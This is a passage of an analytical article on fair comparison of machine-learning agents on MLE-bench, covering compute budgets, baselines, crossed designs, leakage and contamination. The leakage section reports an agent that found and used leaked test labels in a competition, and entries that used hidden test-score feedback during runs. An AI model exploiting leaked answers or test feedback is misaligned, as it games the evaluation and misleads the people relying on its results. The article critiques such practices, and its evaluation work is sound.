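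There is good evidence that unreliable scoring, rather than overfitting to the validation data, caused most of the decline, at least for AIRA2 over 72 hours. If the agents had gradually overfitted, choosing the final submission by the score that guided the search should have worked much worse than choosing it by the score on the untouched 10%. The difference was marginal, and performance kept rising with both methods. The developers do not rule out overfitting in longer searches.

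The experiment does not show which part of the protocol matters most, because it introduced the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside scoring program together. People also had to prepare extra data splits for each competition. This is a small amount of work, and the developers think an agent could do it, but agents on the ordinary benchmark do not get this help.

The time limit can favour one agent design over another in a ranking. An agent with unreliable validation may look strong at 12 hours and weak at 72, while a slower but steadier one may do the opposite. Toledo and colleagues saw the order of their own agents change within a single day. There was a clear gap between two of them after three hours, all were about level after ten, and meaningful gaps reappeared only after 19.

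### Ways to compare agents fairly

The simplest rule is to give every agent the same number of hours. *ScienceFlow* compares agents this way because their hardware varies too much for a common measure of computing. But the ScienceFlow agent could use two GPUs. Its developers estimated that with at most one GPU per competition, it would have won 48, 48 and 47 medals in its three passes, a rate of 63.56% instead of 70.22%. It would then have trailed MLEvolve by 1.7 points instead of leading it by 4.9.

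The estimate may understate how well the agent would do with one GPU. The developers calculated it from records of which runs used two GPUs, without rerunning the agent on one. Limited to one GPU, the agent might have found a solution that needed less compute and still won some of those medals. Its lead remains uncertain until someone runs that test.

GPU-hours account for the number of GPUs but not their type. An agent can do far more in an hour on an H200 than in an hour on an A10, at least if it trains large models. Agents can also spread the same total over different numbers of GPUs. With 24 GPU-hours, AIRA2 won 37 medals on one GPU and 35 on eight, but its percentile rank was 3.1 points higher on eight. At 144 GPU-hours the difference was 7.5 points, so a limit of 24 GPU-hours would hide most of the benefit of running experiments in parallel.

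GPU-hours also leave out the cost of the base model. Chen and colleagues ran MARS, AIDE and AIRA-dojo for 24 hours on identical machines with the same base model, which is a much fairer comparison than copying scores from a leaderboard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS won medals in 43.1% of runs and AIRA-dojo in 24.4%. But MARS cost $60.5 and AIRA-dojo $39.0, partly because MARS puts so much of its memory into each prompt.

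A version of MARS that ran for only four hours cost $9.6 and won medals in 28.4% of runs. It beat AIRA-dojo, which ran for 24 hours and cost four times as much, so a bigger budget cannot explain why MARS did better.

Part of the reason is that MARS considers running time when it decides which solutions to develop. It multiplies a solution's score by (t ÷ L)^−0.07, where t is the solution's running time and L is the time limit. If two solutions score equally well but one takes an hour and the other four, the faster one's adjusted score is about 10% higher. Saving time in this way is part of an agent's method, and a fair comparison should reward it.

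Measuring budgets in money puts tokens and machines into one unit, but prices change and depend on the supplier. The ScienceFlow team tested four base models and ran one on their own servers without caching, a technique that makes repeated prompt text cheaper to process. They had to estimate that model's cost from a public price list at the full uncached rate. The same run might have cost much less with another provider.

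The most informative option is to publish results for a range of budgets. If one agent is ahead at 3, 12, 24 and 72 hours, its lead does not depend on which of those limits the organisers chose. If the lead changes, readers can look at the results for the budget they have. Developers can test many time limits in a single long run by saving the agent's current choice every hour and grading all the saved files afterwards, as Chan and colleagues did in their 100-hour experiment. Testing different numbers of GPUs requires new runs.

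AIRA2's results at 3 and 24 hours come from runs that continued to 72 hours, and an agent that knows it has only three hours might plan differently and do better. The ScienceFlow team plotted the share of runs that had reached a medal at any point so far. That share can never fall, so the curve can't show whether an agent later replaced a medal-winning solution with a worse one. Chan and colleagues graded whatever the agent would have submitted at each hour, and their curve sometimes fell.

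*FML-bench* (2026) seems to suggest that budgets matter less than the evidence above implies. It tested six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, using the same software to run every agent's experiments. The amount of computing an agent used was not significantly associated with its performance, and a simple agent that always built on its best solution nearly matched the best tree-search agent. But the study compared different agents, and an inefficient agent can use a lot of computing and achieve little. The AIRA2 experiments changed the budget of a single agent, so they are better evidence of what extra resources can do. The two results are compatible, since most good agents would score higher with a larger budget, but having a larger budget than a rival does not guarantee a better score.

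### When unequal budgets are reasonable

Comparing methods requires equal budgets, but equal budgets can hide what agents are able to achieve. A company that wants to know whether its agent could speed up AI research should give it the resources of a well-funded laboratory. Limiting it to one A10 for 24 hours could make it look safer than it is. Toledo and colleagues make a similar point about research in general. They argue that hard problems probably need far more computing than the standard setup allows, so results under that limit show little about what agents could eventually do.

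In one competition, a word is missing from each sentence, and the entrant must work out where it was and what it was. Earlier agents had made little progress. AIRA2 trained one model to find the gap and another to fill it. Its results still varied widely between runs after three hours, but all three runs had reached the 100th percentile by 12 hours. The other agents had fewer GPUs, but the result still shows that an agent can solve the problem. A failure on a small budget would have been only weak evidence that agents can't solve it.

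A record like this should be reported with the amount of computing it took, because few other teams can check or match it. Running AIRA2 once on its 30 competitions, for 72 hours each, takes 17,280 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as many as OpenAI's default setup needs for all 75. Nobody has published results for MLEvolve or CobraAgent with that much computing, so it is unknown whether AIRA2 would still be ahead if they had the same budget.

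## Baselines and credit for the gain

An agent's lead over its rivals may not come from the idea its developers credit, even if the lead is larger than chance would explain and the agent used no more hardware or time. The agent may have a stronger base model, or its developers may have compared it with a weak version of an older agent.

### A new model or a new scaffold

On the official leaderboard, Microsoft's R&D-Agent has a medal rate of 22.4% with o1-preview and 35.1% with GPT-5. Baidu's Famou-Agent rose from 43.6% to 59.6% between two versions that both used Gemini 2.5 Pro. At face value, a new base model added about 13 points to R&D-Agent's medal rate, and a new scaffold added 16 points to Famou-Agent's.

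Neither pair is a controlled comparison. R&D-Agent had 24 hours per competition with o1-preview and 12 with GPT-5, so the gain from the model could be larger than 13 points. It could also be smaller, because Microsoft may have improved the scaffold in the months between the two entries. The GPT-5 version produced valid files for 40 of the 75 competitions in every pass, which suggests that the same competitions failed each time or never ran.

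Baidu kept the same base model but could have changed several other things. The earlier version already drew on a knowledge base written by experts and tested candidates in parallel on several machines. If Baidu enlarged either of these, part of the 16-point gain came from extra knowledge or computing. Even if the whole gain came from the scaffold, the two scores cannot show which change was responsible.

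Chen and colleagues, the Google team behind MARS, list the setups of several agents in an appendix. These are some of them, with the medal rates from the same paper:

| Agent | Base model | Medal rate | GPUs and hours | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 29.3% | One A100, 12 hours | None |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% | One V100, 12 hours | None |
| InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | One A800, 12 hours | Unknown |
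| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | One A800, 24 hours | Expert knowledge base |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4% | Two RTX 4090s, 24 hours | Lessons from 407 competitions |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.0% | One A100, 24 hours | None listed |

ML-Master and InternAgent are the best-matched pair. They used the same base model for the same number of hours on similar GPUs, and InternAgent won 16 more medals in 225 runs. That gap is about five standard errors, so it is fairly good evidence that InternAgent had the better scaffold, unless it also had outside knowledge. ML-Master 2.0 and MARS are one medal apart, but they differ in base model, hardware and outside knowledge, so we can infer very little about either scaffold from their near-tie.

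### Three baselines for the same agent

Developers can get a score for an older agent in three ways. They can copy it from the leaderboard, rerun the agent with its original base model, or rerun it with the base model that their own agent uses. AIDE has been through all three, and its medal rate in the Low split was different each time:

| Baseline for AIDE | Base model | Medal rate | Lead of MARS (74.2%) |
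|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the leaderboard | o1-preview | 35.9% | 38.3 points |
| Rerun with the original model | o1-preview | 45.9% | 28.3 points |
| Rerun with the new agent's model | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.0% | 21.2 points |

MARS's apparent lead over the copied baseline score is almost twice its lead over the baseline rerun on MARS's own base model. Only the comparison with the rerun comes close to measuring the scaffold's effect, because the others also include the effect of using Gemini 3 Pro.

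Developers often copy a baseline's published score because it requires no new runs, but the score reflects the model, hardware and software the old agent used. They can also copy the wrong figure. MLAB's medal rate is 0.8% in OpenAI's paper and 1.6% on its leaderboard, so an agent with a rate of 56.4% does either 70 or 35 times as well, depending on which figure its developers copied. Either way, a ratio to such a weak baseline is almost uninformative.

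Rerunning a baseline agent with its original model helps show how much the setup around the agent, such as hardware and software, affects the score. When Toledo and colleagues reran AIDE with a faster GPU and different software, it gained ten points over the old score. A team that copies the old score could mistake those ten points for an improvement in its own agent.

A rerun with the new model is the fairest of the three if the developers run the old agent properly. But they know their own agent much better and have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival. In the MARS experiments, AIRA-dojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 24.4% of runs over the whole benchmark, while its leaderboard entry with OpenAI's o3 had reached 31.6%. The difference could be due to the model, the less powerful GPU, or poor tuning of AIRA-dojo in the rerun. Chen and colleagues could have tested the last explanation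 by also running AIRA-dojo with o3, but they used only Gemini models.

### MARS and its controlled comparison

Chen and colleagues are unusually clear about which scores they copied. They print the leaderboard results in one part of their main table and their own reruns in another. In their own runs, each agent made three passes with each of two base models, all on identical machines:

| Scaffold | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gain from the newer model |
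|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 23.1% | 32.4% | 9.3 points |
| AIRA-dojo | 24.4% | 37.8% | 13.3 points |
| MARS | 43.1% | 56.0% | 12.9 points |

This is strong evidence that MARS is a better scaffold than the other two, at least as the Google team ran them. It beat AIRA-dojo by about 18 points with either model, which is at least 6 standard errors. MARS with the older model also beat both rivals with the newer one. The gaps between AIRA-dojo and AIDE are only 1.3 and 5.3 points, or 1 to 1.5 standard errors, which is too small to show that AIRA-dojo is better.

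It is less certain which parts of MARS produced the gain. The paper names three main ideas: splitting the code into separate modules, penalising slow solutions during the search, and comparing each new solution with the best earlier one to extract a lesson. In tests on the Low split, removing any of them lowered the medal rate. But MARS also looks up suitable model designs on the web before it starts, and has other agents prepare and analyse the data. The published tests do not remove these steps, so part of the 18 points could come from them.

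The evidence for the individual ideas in MARS is also weaker than that for the whole agent. With the penalty on slow solutions, 19.5% of the solutions MARS tried improved on its best validation score so far, compared with 16.1% without it. The standard errors are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the gap is only about 1.7 times its own standard error.

MARS also has to assign credit during a run. When a solution scores better than the last, the agent has to explain which change in the code was responsible. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 3,611 of these explanations and judged 88% of them correct. The researchers checked 20 by hand and agreed with 18, but that sample is small (the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%). Neither check involved rerunning the code with and without the change, so an explanation could have been judged correct even if the score rose by luck.

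### ML-Master 2.0 and the 407 competitions

In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) report a medal rate of 56.4% for ML-Master 2.0, compared with 29.3% for the original ML-Master. They credit the gain to a three-level memory system that keeps raw records of current experiments, short summaries of finished ones, and general lessons from other competitions.

The two agents differ in at least four other ways. The new agent uses a newer DeepSeek model and runs for 24 hours instead of 12, on two RTX 4090s instead of one A100. It also prepared on 407 Kaggle competitions outside MLE-bench to fill the third level of its memory. Zhu and colleagues copied their baseline scores from MLE-bench because running the whole benchmark is expensive, so their main table cannot support the claim that the gain came from the memory system.

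They did test the memory directly, by removing one level at a time and running the agent once on the Low split:

| Version of ML-Master 2.0 | Medals out of 22 | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 16 | 72.7% |
| Without lessons from other competitions | 12 | 54.5% |
| Without summaries of finished experiments | 13 | 59.1% |
| Without records of current experiments | 5 | 22.7% |

The result in the last row is clear but unsurprising, because without those records the agent can't use its experimental results to improve its code and has nothing to summarise.

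The lessons from other competitions seem to matter most among the remaining parts, although a difference of four medals in one pass is thin evidence. Even if the agent without the lessons had won no medal that the complete agent missed, a four-to-nothing split would occur between two equally good agents 12.5% of the time. If the effect is real, much of the agent's lead depends on its preparation. Without the lessons, it won medals in 54.5% of the Low competitions, only six percentage points more than the original ML-Master, even though it still had the newer model, the extra hours and the second GPU.

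Learning from old competitions is legitimate, and people do it too. But another agent might benefit just as much from the same 407 competitions. To credit the memory system itself, the researchers would have to give a rival agent the same lessons, perhaps as plain text in its prompt, and show that ML-Master 2.0 used them better.

### Search procedure or basic operations

Many papers present a new way of searching among candidate solutions as their main contribution. The search procedure selects the script to work on next. A scaffold also has basic operations, such as AIDE's draft, debug and improve, which determine what the base model is asked to do with that script.

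Toledo and colleagues varied search and operations separately in AIRA-dojo. When they kept AIDE's operations but replaced its simple search with more elaborate methods, they saw no clear gain. They then redesigned the operations, partly by showing the base model only the relevant part of the agent's history. The best combination of search and operations raised the medal rate in the Low split from 39.6% to 47.7%. An elaborate search helps little if each step seldom produces anything worth exploring, so a team that changes both parts should not credit the search alone.

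*FML-bench* isolates the search further. All six of its agents used GPT-5.4, and the benchmark replaced their own code editors with a shared one that makes a single call to the language model for each edit. Each agent kept its own prompts, memory and search procedure. It could run 100 experiments per task, and the researchers repeated every task three times, for a total of 324 runs. They measured how far each agent improved on a starting solution:

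improvement = max(0, (agent's score − starting score) ÷ |best possible score − worst possible score|)

On a task scored by accuracy, an agent that goes from 0.60 to 0.79 has an improvement of 0.19. These are the averages over the 18 tasks:

| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the validation score improves | 0.192 |
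| AIDE | Improves the best script or debugs a failed one | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several groups of solutions | 0.151 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Pursues a fixed list of ideas separately | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

The simplest agent and the most complicated one nearly tied, which shows that complexity alone does not make a search procedure better. A developer who reports a gain from elaborate search should therefore include a simple search as a baseline. But the procedures were not all equivalent, since Autoresearch did much better than AIRA.

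Autoresearch's mean was 0.060 above AIRA's, and about 80% of that gap comes from two of the 18 tasks, one on privacy and one on continual learning. AIRA also did badly on win rate, which large gains on a few tasks cannot dominate. In a comparison of seven agents, it beat its opponents in 28% of task-by-task comparisons, against 56% for Autoresearch.

The researchers built the seventh agent themselves after noticing that simple search did well on tasks where small changes often helped but got stuck on others. Their agent starts with simple search and explores several directions once progress stops. It had the highest mean improvement, 0.208. This fits their explanation, but they designed the agent after seeing the other agents' results and tested it on the same 18 tasks, so it still needs a test on new ones.

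These results don't show that AIRA is a bad agent, because *FML-bench* removed the agents' own editors and some supporting systems to make the comparison fair. It acknowledges that this may understate what the original agents can do. AIRA-dojo's developers had found that the basic operations matter a lot, so their agent may have lost more than the others. When Chen and colleagues ran AIRA-dojo and AIDE with each agent's own parts in place, AIRA-dojo scored at least as well as AIDE.

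### The same models in two scaffolds

The value of a scaffold can also depend on the base model. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, ran nine models in two scaffolds each on the Low split. (Du also led the work on MLEvolve.) One scaffold was their own, which lets the model decide what to do next. The other was a general-purpose coding agent, either Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex:

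| Base model | Du and colleagues' scaffold | General coding agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) | +4.5 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) | +7.6 |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) | −10.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) | −13.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) | −4.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) | 0 |
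| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) | −4.5 |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | −3.0 |

On average, the specialised scaffold was only about two points better than the general ones. It helped some models and seemed to hurt others. GPT-5.6 Sol led in the specialised scaffold and GLM-5.3 in the general ones, so the winner of a model leaderboard could depend on which scaffold its organisers chose.

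Chance could explain much of this. The larger models' scores are all multiples of one medal in 22, which is consistent with a single pass each, so a change of one medal each was enough to make GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 swap places. The small models' scores are consistent with three passes each. Among these models, Nex-N2.5-mini went from the best of three to the worst, losing seven medals in 66 runs, which is stronger evidence of a real difference but not conclusive. The general column also mixes Claude Code with Codex, so it does not compare all the models in one scaffold.

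The results are much clearer about MLExpert, the model that Du and colleagues trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Training raised its medal rate by 34.8 percentage points in their own scaffold and 27.3 in Claude Code. Because the gain is large in both, most of it must come from the model rather than from a lucky match with one scaffold. The extra 7.5 points in their own scaffold could come from training MLExpert there, but they amount to only five medals in 66 runs.

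The paper also reports the medal rate after each stage of training, which helps show where the 34.8-point gain came from. Training on general examples of coding and tool use added 9.1 points. Examples of machine-learning work, mostly produced by a stronger model called GLM-5.2, added 15.1. The new reinforcement-learning method, which rewards the model after each experiment instead of at the end of the run, added the last 10.6. About 70% of the gain therefore came from imitating recorded examples. The new method still deserves credit, because two standard reinforcement-learning methods starting from the same point lowered the medal rate from 62.1% to 60.6% and 56.1%.

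### Praxist against Claude Code

Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim about a scaffold called Praxist, developed by the company Sapient Intelligence. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, they report that it won medals in 80.0% of the 75 competitions at about a twelfth of the cost of Claude Code's model calls. In each round, 12 agents work on deliberately different designs. Language models in other roles then review the results and decide which findings the next round should build on, test further or avoid.

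Li and colleagues ran their own baseline instead of copying one, and both agents used the same pool of H100 GPUs under the same time limits. Each made one pass over the benchmark:

| | Praxist | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Medals | 60 (80.0%) | 55 (73.3%) |
| Gold, silver, bronze | 49, 10, 1 | 34, 16, 5 |
| Low, Medium, High medals | 20, 31, 9 | 18, 29, 8 |
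| Better raw score, where both have one | 33 competitions | 36 competitions |
| Cost of model calls | US$3,054 | US$38,370 |

Praxist's lead of five medals in one pass is not statistically significant. Claude Code won medals in at least four competitions where Praxist won none, so Praxist must have won medals in at least nine where Claude Code won none. Two equally good agents would split 13 such competitions nine to four or more unevenly about 27% of the time. After a screen for cheating, Claude Code has no score in five competitions, which count as failures. It would have tied with Praxist if it had won medals in all five without cheating.

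The two agents are even closer on raw scores. Of the 70 competitions that both completed, Claude Code scored better in 36, Praxist scored better in 33, and they tied in one. Praxist's advantage comes from where its scores fell relative to the medal thresholds. In a competition on grading essays, Praxist scored 0.838 and won gold, while Claude Code scored 0.831 and won no medal. In another, on detecting breast cancer in scans, Claude Code won by a much wider margin, 0.472 to 0.275, but this added only one medal to its count.

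Praxist's 15 extra golds are harder to attribute to chance, but the way its developers chose which results to report could explain many of them. For each competition, they report the "highest-scoring official attempt" that passed their integrity checks. They probably used test scores to choose it, though they do not say so outright. In their description of the benchmark, an official score is the one MLE-bench's grader gives a submission, which is a test score. They also selected results after the runs had ended. In nine competitions, they discarded the best attempt and everything related to it, then substituted a clean submission from another agent.

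If so, the 80.0% is closer to a best-of-many score than to an ordinary medal rate. The developers rejected 90,423 attempts during their checks, about 1,200 per competition on average, so the total number of attempts must have been larger. For Claude Code, they describe one accepted score in each of 70 competitions and do not mention a similar choice among attempts. In Toledo and colleagues' experiments, choosing by test score added 9 to 13 points, which is more than Praxist's 6.7-point lead.

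The two agents also use different base models. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the weaker one, as its much lower price may suggest, the difference counts in favour of Praxist's scaffold. Some indirect evidence also suggests that the scaffold or its larger budget helps. Praxist won 20 medals in the Low split, while a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 14 in the scaffold that Du and colleagues built. But the preview version had half the time and one GPU, and it had to choose its own final submission.

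The cost comparison has the same weakness. Praxist used many tokens, reading about 115.5 billion and writing 1.1 billion, but about 96% of what it read was repeated text, for which DeepSeek charges less than 1% of its normal price. At the normal price, the same tokens would have cost about US$52,000, more than Claude Code did. Praxist's users would benefit from the discount, but Claude Code might also have been much cheaper with DeepSeek's model. Without a test of Claude Code on that model, the saving cannot be credited to Praxist's design.

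### The crossed design

Li and colleagues tested Praxist with DeepSeek and Claude Code with Opus, but not Praxist with Opus or Claude Code with DeepSeek. A crossed design, in which every model runs in every scaffold, would let them separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model, provided all four combinations used the same rule for choosing submissions.

The MARS experiments contain a complete example. Let A be MARS and B be AIDE, with 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 for Gemini 3 Pro:

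scaffold effect = ½ × [(A1 − B1) + (A2 − B2)] = ½ × (20.0 + 23.6) = 21.8 points

model effect = ½ × [(A2 − A1) + (B2 − B1)] = ½ × (12.9 + 9.3) = 11.1 points

interaction = (A2 − B2) − (A1 − B1) = 23.6 − 20.0 = 3.6 points

The interaction measures how much the scaffold's advantage depends on the model. Here its standard error is about 3.4 points, so there is no good evidence that the advantage depends on the model. If the interaction were large, the better scaffold would depend on the model, and developers would have to name the model when comparing scaffolds.

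If only two of the four results had been published, the scaffold's apparent effect would depend on which two. MARS with the newer model beats AIDE with the older one by 32.9 points, which is the scaffold effect plus the model effect. MARS with the older model beats AIDE with the newer one by 10.7 points, which is the scaffold effect minus the model effect. A reader who credited the scaffold with the whole gap would overestimate its effect by about 11 points in the first case and underestimate it by about 11 in the second.

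A fair comparison gives every combination the same hardware, hours and outside knowledge. Researchers can also vary hardware as a further dimension, as AIRA2 did with one to eight GPUs. To credit a particular idea within a scaffold, they have to remove it while keeping everything else the same, and repeat the test with more than one model.

Crossed designs, which run every scaffold with every model, take a lot of compute but are feasible. One pass over the 22 competitions in the Low split, at 24 hours each on one GPU, takes 528 GPU-hours. Four scaffolds with four models and three passes each would take 25,344, about as much as 14 passes over the full benchmark. Developers have already used far more than that on the separate entries in OpenAI's table. They would learn more about which scaffold to copy from a shared experiment of this size, although with only 22 competitions it could reliably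 detect only large differences.

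## Leaked answers, contamination and rule-breaking

A comparison that runs every scaffold with every model can still favour the wrong agent if that agent won some of its medals with answers it got through leakage, contamination or rule-breaking.

Leakage is a flaw in a task's files that reveals the hidden answers. In Random Acts of Pizza, agents predict whether an online request for a free pizza succeeded, and one of the supplied data fields reveals the outcome. An agent that trains a model on all the fields could benefit from this leak without noticing it.

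Contamination happens earlier, when a base model's training data includes a task's data or published solutions. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of Kaggle's well-known dataset of Titanic passengers, and it reproduced several more rows. The Titanic competition is not among the benchmark's 75, but models could reproduce data from those competitions too.

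Rule-breaking is something the agent or its developers do during a run. An agent that downloads a winner's code and submits that code's output has broken the rules, even if the task's files are sound and the agent's base model has never seen the competition. Using the hidden test score to guide a run also breaks the rules.

### Four competitions that reveal their answers

OpenAI lists four competitions whose files give away the test labels:

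| Competition | What agents must predict | What the leak allows |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-modal Gesture Recognition | The gestures a person makes in a recording | Reading the labels |
| Smartphone Decimeter 2022 | A phone's exact position | A perfect score |
| HuBMAP Kidney Segmentation | The outlines of structures in kidney tissue | A nearly perfect score |
| Random Acts of Pizza | Whether a request succeeded | A perfect score |

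OpenAI has left all four in the benchmark, although its own notes recommend dropping the pizza competition.

Agents can find these leaks by themselves. In September 2025, an agent from Operand found and used the leak in the gesture competition. Its developers noticed the perfect score when they read the logs, and reported the fault to OpenAI. Operand's row on the leaderboard has no tick for known leakage, and the table does not show whether that run counted towards Operand's medal rate.

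### What the "known leakage" column means

Developers self-report the ticks in this column for submissions after 24 April 2025, so an agent without a tick may also have used leaked labels. Only Disarray and LoongFlow, the top two agents in early 2026, had ticks.

The ticks cover more than the four faulty competitions. LoongFlow used test scores to decide which solutions to develop further, and Disarray also used test feedback, according to its developers. Such feedback can help in any of the 75 competitions.

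The column also disadvantages candid developers. A critic who read the published code of many entries argued that two agents without ticks had also used the hidden test set. Baidu's published code for Famou-Agent graded each candidate on the test set and added a bonus for medals. Baidu's team had said that the agent received feedback only from a separate validation set, and the published code may not be the code that produced its scores.

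The other agent, Leeroo, stopped as soon as the grader reported a medal, as its developers disclosed. A medal report gives the agent much less information than a full score, but it still helps, because an agent that keeps working can replace a medal-winning solution with a worse one.

By May 2026, entrants were explicitly addressing test feedback in their submissions. The entrant warlockee stated in the Orze proposal that its scaffold gave the agent no signals from the test set during a run. Such a statement is better than none, but readers still have to take the entrant's word for it.

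### How much the leaks could be worth

The four leaking competitions account for up to 12 medals, or 5.3 percentage points of the medal rate. In the worst case, an agent with a tick won all 12 through leaks and would otherwise have won none. The early-2026 table would then change as follows:

| Agent | Published medals | Medals in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 175 (77.8%) | 163 (72.4%) |
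| LoongFlow | 141 (62.7%) | 129 (57.3%) |
| MLEvolve | 138 (61.3%) | 138 (61.3%) |
| PiEvolve, 24 hours | 138 (61.3%) | 138 (61.3%) |
| Famou-Agent 2.0, earlier entry | 134 (59.6%) | 134 (59.6%) |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 127 (56.4%) | 127 (56.4%) |

Disarray would still be first, but its lead over the best agents without a tick would shrink from 16.4 points to 11.1. LoongFlow would fall from second to fifth.

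This probably overstates the effect of the four leaks, because a strong agent would have won some of those medals without them. If LoongFlow would have won 60% of them anyway, about its usual rate, the leaks added only about five medals, and removing those would drop it to fourth. Other agents may also have benefited from the leaks. If MLEvolve also won all 12 medals, removing the four competitions would leave LoongFlow ahead of it. Anyone could check this by using the submitted grading reports to recalculate every agent's medal rate without those competitions.

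The calculation could also understate the total effect of leaks, because OpenAI's list contains only those that people have reported. Each further leaking competition could add 1.3 points. Leaks seem unlikely to account for Disarray's whole lead, because that would require at least 13 leaking competitions, nine more than OpenAI lists, in which Disarray won every medal through a leak and its rivals won none.

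Test feedback is a much more serious problem for Disarray's lead. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues, choosing the final solution by test score added 9 to 13 points, a range that includes the 11.1-point lead Disarray keeps after the worst-case correction. Those experiments used older agents on easier competitions, so the figures may not apply to Disarray.

More recent evidence suggests that how much an agent gains from seeing test scores depends on how well it chooses without them. When Brilliantov and colleagues tested several versions of their agent on 14 competitions, choosing by test score added 1.8 points for a version that could delegate work to subagents, 8.3 for one with three independent sessions, and 19.7 for one whose three sessions exchanged messages. Without Disarray's code or a rerun that hides the test scores, nobody outside the company can tell how much of its lead came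 from seeing them.

### Contamination tests from 2024

Chan and colleagues tested for contamination in two ways, both with GPT-4o. They first measured how familiar its base model was with each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, where winners often explain their methods. Familiarity was the average probability that the model gave each token, based on the text before it. This probability is usually higher for text the model saw in training. They found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance.

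The researchers then rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove the competition's name, references to Kaggle and unnecessary details. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.5% of runs with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the disguised ones. The standard errors were 0.6 and 1.0 points, so a 95% interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points. The experiment rules out a large effect, but it could have missed a drop of a quarter in GPT-4o's medal rate. The model might also have recognised some competitions from their data, which the researchers did not disguise.

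These results are reassuring about GPT-4o but are weak evidence about current agents. An agent that wins medals in under 9% of runs may be unable to carry out a winning method even if its base model has memorised it, whereas a stronger agent could use it to win a medal. Chan and colleagues say their tests "make no guarantees about future models". They also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its interface kept blocking the model's output as recitation, which suggests memorised text but doesn't prove it.

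### What researchers have tested since

The checks on newer models are weaker than the 2024 experiments in that they mostly look for copied solutions and do not measure whether contamination raises the medal rate.

*MLE-STAR* (2025) presents an agent that searches the web for suitable models. The paper compared the agent's final solutions with 25 Kaggle discussions from seven competitions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified all 75 pairs of solution and discussion as sufficiently different. But seven competitions are a small sample, and an agent can take the decisive idea from a discussion and still write a solution that looks new.

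Brilliantov and colleagues ran a larger check with models from 2026, comparing their agents' code with 1,350 real solutions, and flagged no pairs. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but like the earlier check, it cannot detect copied ideas.

*AutoMind* (2025) notes that most MLE-bench competitions date from before 2023 and that base models have probably seen them, so its developers added two tasks from recent competitions.

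The evidence of contamination is stronger in software benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder. In a more direct test on a music task, the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro output four vocal ranges that were in the hidden test's checks but not in the instructions.

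OpenAI stopped using the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified because, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. MLE-bench requires agents to train a working model, so remembered answers are harder to use there than on a benchmark of code fixes. Even so, the 2024 result may not hold for the models of 2026.

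Contamination affects comparisons between base models most. If two scaffolds use the same base model, both have access to the same memorized material, and much of the effect should cancel out. But *AgentGA* (2026), which compares two agents on public Kaggle competitions, points out that scaffolds may differ in how well they exploit what a model has memorized. Nobody has measured that difference.

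The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to use competitions that began after the models' training data ends. *TML-Bench* (2026) does this for tabular data. Its earliest competition opened in late October 2025, every model it tests has an earlier cutoff, and agents have no internet access during their runs. Benchmarks that take this approach must keep adding competitions, because each new model may have been trained on the old ones.

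### Web search and training on Kaggle tasks

An agent with web access can find a winning solution during the run, even if its base model is not contaminated. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, warn that searches by agents such as MLE-STAR and MARS could return winners' write-ups of the competition being tested. The papers on these agents do not report limiting searches to other competitions. This shows that the agents had an opportunity to break the rules, but not that either did so.

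Knowledge bases and memories of earlier tasks create a similar risk. Some developers exclude the benchmark's competitions by name, as Zhu and colleagues did for ML-Master 2.0, but a later edition can still contain the answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of two mathematics competitions on Kaggle. The second built on the first, and one of its gold-medal solutions reused code from the first competition's winner. An agent tested on the first could therefore learn the winning method from the second.

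Jin and colleagues designed a benchmark to prevent this. They grouped 160 competitions by subject and held out 12 for testing. None of the other 148 was a later edition of a test competition or could have reused its solutions. Lessons from the 148 raised an agent's average normalised score on the test competitions by 123.9%, with statistically significant gains in 11 of the 12. A large gain from outside knowledge is therefore not evidence of cheating.

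Training a base model on Kaggle tasks also raises the question of contamination. Du and colleagues trained MLExpert on recorded runs from a pool of 288 machine-learning tasks, after removing competitions that overlapped with MLE-bench. This rules out the most obvious contamination, but other editions of the removed competitions may remain in the pool.

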